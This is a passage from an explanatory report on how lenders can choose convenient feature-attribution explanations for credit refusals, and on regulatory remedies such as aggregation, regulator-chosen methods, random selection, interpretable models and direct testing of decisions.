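| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Heavy borrowing | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The average for heavy borrowing, 3 in the last column, is hard to interpret. Heavy borrowing has a Shapley share of 2 points, and fixing it would lower the score by 4, but the 3 measures neither. The average therefore does not correspond to a definite claim, and Shanklin and colleagues consider such a claim necessary for testing faithfulness.

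Averaging also lets the lender influence the result by choosing which methods to include. If it added three versions of SHAP that gave the same figures as Baseline Shapley, the averages for credit history and borrowing would fall to 2.4, and a two-reason letter would again name missed payments and inquiries. Giving more weight to methods that agree would make this tactic more effective. Other systems add more settings, such as the penalty in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) for features whose direction differs between methods.

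Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights mathematically, to get the best result on a chosen test. For tests that measure squared error, including infidelity, they prove that

combined error = weighted average of the separate errors − disagreement

Disagreement here is the weighted average of the squared differences between each method's predictions and those of the combination. It is never negative, so the combination does at least as well as the methods do on average, though not necessarily as well as the best one.

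| Infidelity test | Baseline Shapley | One at a time | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one factor at a time | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Replace all four together | 0 | 16 | 4 |

Optimizing for the first test would put all the weight on one-at-a-time replacement, and optimizing for the second would put it all on Baseline Shapley. A lender that can choose the test can therefore still choose what the letter says. In Decker and colleagues' experiments on one image model, weights chosen for stability gave an instability score of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for a simple average and 0.64 for weights chosen for faithfulness.

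The tests themselves can also be unreliable. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations and checked which measures detected the damage. Infidelity failed when they shuffled an explanation, and measures that reward simplicity rated the damaged version above the original.

Voting is useful only if agreement is a sign of accuracy. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses language models to collect the claims in many explanations and keep the claims that most explanations share. It argues that a claim repeated in independent explanations is more likely to reflect a genuine relationship in the data. But explanations of the same model are seldom independent, and a vote cannot remove errors they share. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which concerns detecting poultry disease from recordings, warns that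 explanations from different models and methods can agree in highlighting constant background noise. Those explanations may correctly show that a model uses the noise, but their agreement does not make the noise a sign of disease.

A firm can also train the model so that explanation methods agree about it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to minimise

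(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two methods

The experiments used Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two methods, with λ set at 0.5. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that both methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, increasing agreement reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

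Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to test whether the methods agreed only because their explanations had become meaningless. On the electricity data, LIME put a random feature in its top five 11.8% of the time for ordinary models and 9.1% for models trained to make the methods agree. This is reasonable evidence that the explanations had not become meaningless, but it does not show that they ranked the real features correctly.

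The datasets had only six or seven features before this addition, and the training procedure does not work directly with the tree-based models that many lenders use. The procedure would also be hard to police because its formula resembles the one a firm could use to train a model that hides an awkward factor. If two methods agree only because they use the same reference profile, changing the profile can still change the main reason.

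### Letting somebody else choose

A regulator has less reason than the lender to prefer a convenient explanation. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator that sees only a summary of a lender's model, based on a few variables. The lender may use a complex model if the regulator accepts the summary. A generic summary uses the variables that best describe the model overall, while a targeted one uses those most relevant to the regulator's concern, such as differences between groups.

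They tested these rules with a model trained on the credit records of over 200,000 borrowers, using more than 500 features. Without any rule, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Limiting the lender to a very simple model reduced this gap by only 1 point. The generic summary reduced it to 0.9 points, and the targeted one nearly eliminated it.

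This supports giving the choice to someone who is looking for faults. However, the regulator in this study had one clear concern and controlled which model the lender used. Applicants who receive a refusal letter may be concerned about an error, discrimination or how to qualify next time, so no single target suits them all.

An outside auditor could choose the explanation instead of the lender, but a lender that hires its own auditor can look for one that will choose what the lender wants. To prevent this, a public body would have to assign the auditor, as in the proposals for credit ratings.

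Whoever chooses the explanation needs access to the model. Bordt and colleagues say an examiner must at least know which inputs the model uses and be able to submit hypothetical applicants. This does not require the source code or training data, so it exposes fewer trade secrets. With this access, an examiner can calculate Baseline Shapley exactly for four factors by testing 16 combinations. Twenty factors would require more than a million, so the examiner would probably have to test a sample of them or have the lender run the regulator's software on the lender's computers.

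Lenders could still influence the choice by lobbying. A regulator with few specialists would probably rely on lenders and software vendors to help it choose a method, and those companies would have an incentive to recommend one that seldom produced awkward reasons. A captured regulator could do more damage than a single lender, because its choice would affect every applicant.

Drawing the explanation method at random from an approved list would make the choice harder to influence case by case. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, the lender could limit an awkward factor to 100 letters by choosing between two methods each time, or to 250 by filing the more convenient one. A random draw for each letter would put the factor in 275 letters on average, and the lender could not lower that number by comparing the methods beforehand.

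Random selection is hard to justify to applicants, though. Two people with identical records could receive different reasons, and someone with an error in her file might learn of it only if the right method were drawn. Random selection would work better for choosing the extra methods an examiner uses in an inspection, because the lender would find it harder to train its model against them in advance.

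### Requiring simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that firms making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, such as short scorecards, instead of explaining black-box ones. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues report in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022) that Rudin calls the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a "myth". Her evidence is that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, which describes most credit data.

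Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, also want policymakers to distinguish built-in explanations from post hoc ones, especially in high-risk uses. They have a commercial interest, because they run a company that has developed its own technique for explainable models.

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1. XGBoost beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by 0.015 to 0.19. The paper's own interpretable neural network came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets, so a more flexible interpretable model can recover much of the loss.

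In lending, Blattner and colleagues found that their simple model predicted risk considerably worse than the complex ones. This is evidence against requiring a regression with only a few variables, but many interpretable models are less restricted than that. In their theory, a simple model is still best when the interests of lender and regulator differ greatly or when simplicity reduces accuracy only a little. Interpretable models can also require more computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

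A model that only adds up separate factors removes one source of conflicting explanations. It has no joint effects to divide, so Baseline Shapley and one-at-a-time replacement give the same figures when they use the same reference profile. But the lender can still choose the profile, as in the two-number example, and choose among equally accurate simple models.

The lender may use post hoc explanations to build the simple model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) trains a complex model, ranks its features with explanation tools, and uses the ranking to select features for an interpretable model. Someone who wanted to keep a factor out of future letters could choose a tool that ranked it low. The final model would be transparent, but an applicant would not learn how the lender chose its features.

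*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that transparent models such as rule lists, decision trees and additive models also become harder to follow as they grow. A scorecard with 300 entries would let an examiner verify every point, but the lender would still have to decide which entries to mention in a letter.

### Testing decisions instead of explanations

Bordt and colleagues base their case against post hoc explanations in adversarial settings on the purposes of the law. Lawmakers want explanations to build trust and help people challenge decisions or qualify next time, and only a true explanation can do this. But Bordt and colleagues see no single true reason behind a complex model's output, so a provider can pick from many plausible explanations.

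Researchers found more than 100 possible counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data. In a test on a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another. Explanations can also look normal when a model is useless. SHAP's explanations for a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for a version trained on random labels, which had 36% accuracy.

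Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it. With that access, she can test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups, and no longer needs the firm's explanations. Access to the code and training data would let her run more tests, but it would not show which of several accurate explanations was correct. They conclude that a regulator unwilling to leave firms any discretion would have to ban black-box models. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where interests conflict.

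The argument is convincing for an examiner investigating discrimination, if the firm does not alter its answers during the audit. It is less convincing for an applicant, who cannot query the model. A test of approval rates would not show her that her borrowing figure was wrong, so she would still need the reasons for the decision in her case or access to her data.

Examiners can also test whether a letter's advice would work. Arunkumar V asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to rate explanations of refusals that had several reasons. Its ratings of whether the reasons were correct were only slightly better than chance at identifying explanations whose advice would work, with an AUROC of 0.62. The AUROC was 0.97 when the model instead rated whether acting on the explanation would succeed.

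An examiner with the lender's model could test a letter by changing the factors it names to values typical of people who only just passed, then rerunning the model. If these changes removed the same points as in the opening example, a letter naming only missed payments would fail. Both two-reason letters would pass, so the test would rule out inadequate advice without settling which method to use.

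### An economic argument against full explanation

Mohammadi and colleagues use an economic model to show that requiring full explanation can make customers worse off. Two firms compete on quality, price and explanations, and every customer buys from one of them. Leaving out a constant, a customer's benefit is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer values quality, and p is the price. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 to 1. d is the distance between the explanation a customer wants and the one the firm offers, and t measures how much that mismatch matters. Explanations cost the firm nothing and do not affect the product's quality.

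If the firms use different explanation methods, some customers prefer one firm because its explanations suit them better. Fuller explanations reduce the effect of the mismatch, so customers become more willing to switch and the firms have to cut their prices. When customers choose mainly on explanations, solving the model gives each firm a profit of

t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β)

where β measures the cost of quality. With t and β both equal to 1, profit falls from about 0.49 with no explanation to 0.04 when ξ is 0.9. At full explanation it is slightly negative, so the firms leave the market and customers lose the product.

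Mohammadi and colleagues still find that mandatory explanation generally benefits society as a whole. In the same market, total welfare rises with the level of explanation until the firms start losing money, at a ξ of about 0.986 in this numerical example. They also find that unregulated firms with different methods would withhold some information even though providing it costs nothing, because full explanation makes price competition fiercer.

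The model has little bearing on explainer shopping. No customer in it is refused the product, and firms choose their explanation method before they start competing. It measures how much a firm explains and assumes no manipulation, but a lender could explain a large share of a decision and still have selected the most convenient explanation.

### Which choices each rule removes

The table assumes that the lender follows each rule and cannot change the approved list of methods.

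| Rule | Explanation method | Settings and reference profile | Random seed | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every leading reason | Removed within the approved list | Removed only if the list fixes them | Removed only if the list fixes it | Remains |
| Average several methods | Removed if the methods and weights are fixed | Removed only if fixed for every method | Reduced by averaging several runs | Remains |
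| Train methods to agree | Reduced | Mostly remains | Remains | Remains, with extra training settings |
| Regulator chooses | Removed | Removed if the regulator chooses them too | Removed if the regulator chooses it too | Remains |
| Random draw for each letter | Removed | Removed if the draw includes them | Removed if the draw includes it | Remains |
| Require a simple additive model | Reduced, since there are no joint effects to divide | Reference profile remains | Removed if the calculation is exact | Reduced |
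| Test decisions directly | Remains | Remains | Remains | Limited to models that pass the tests |
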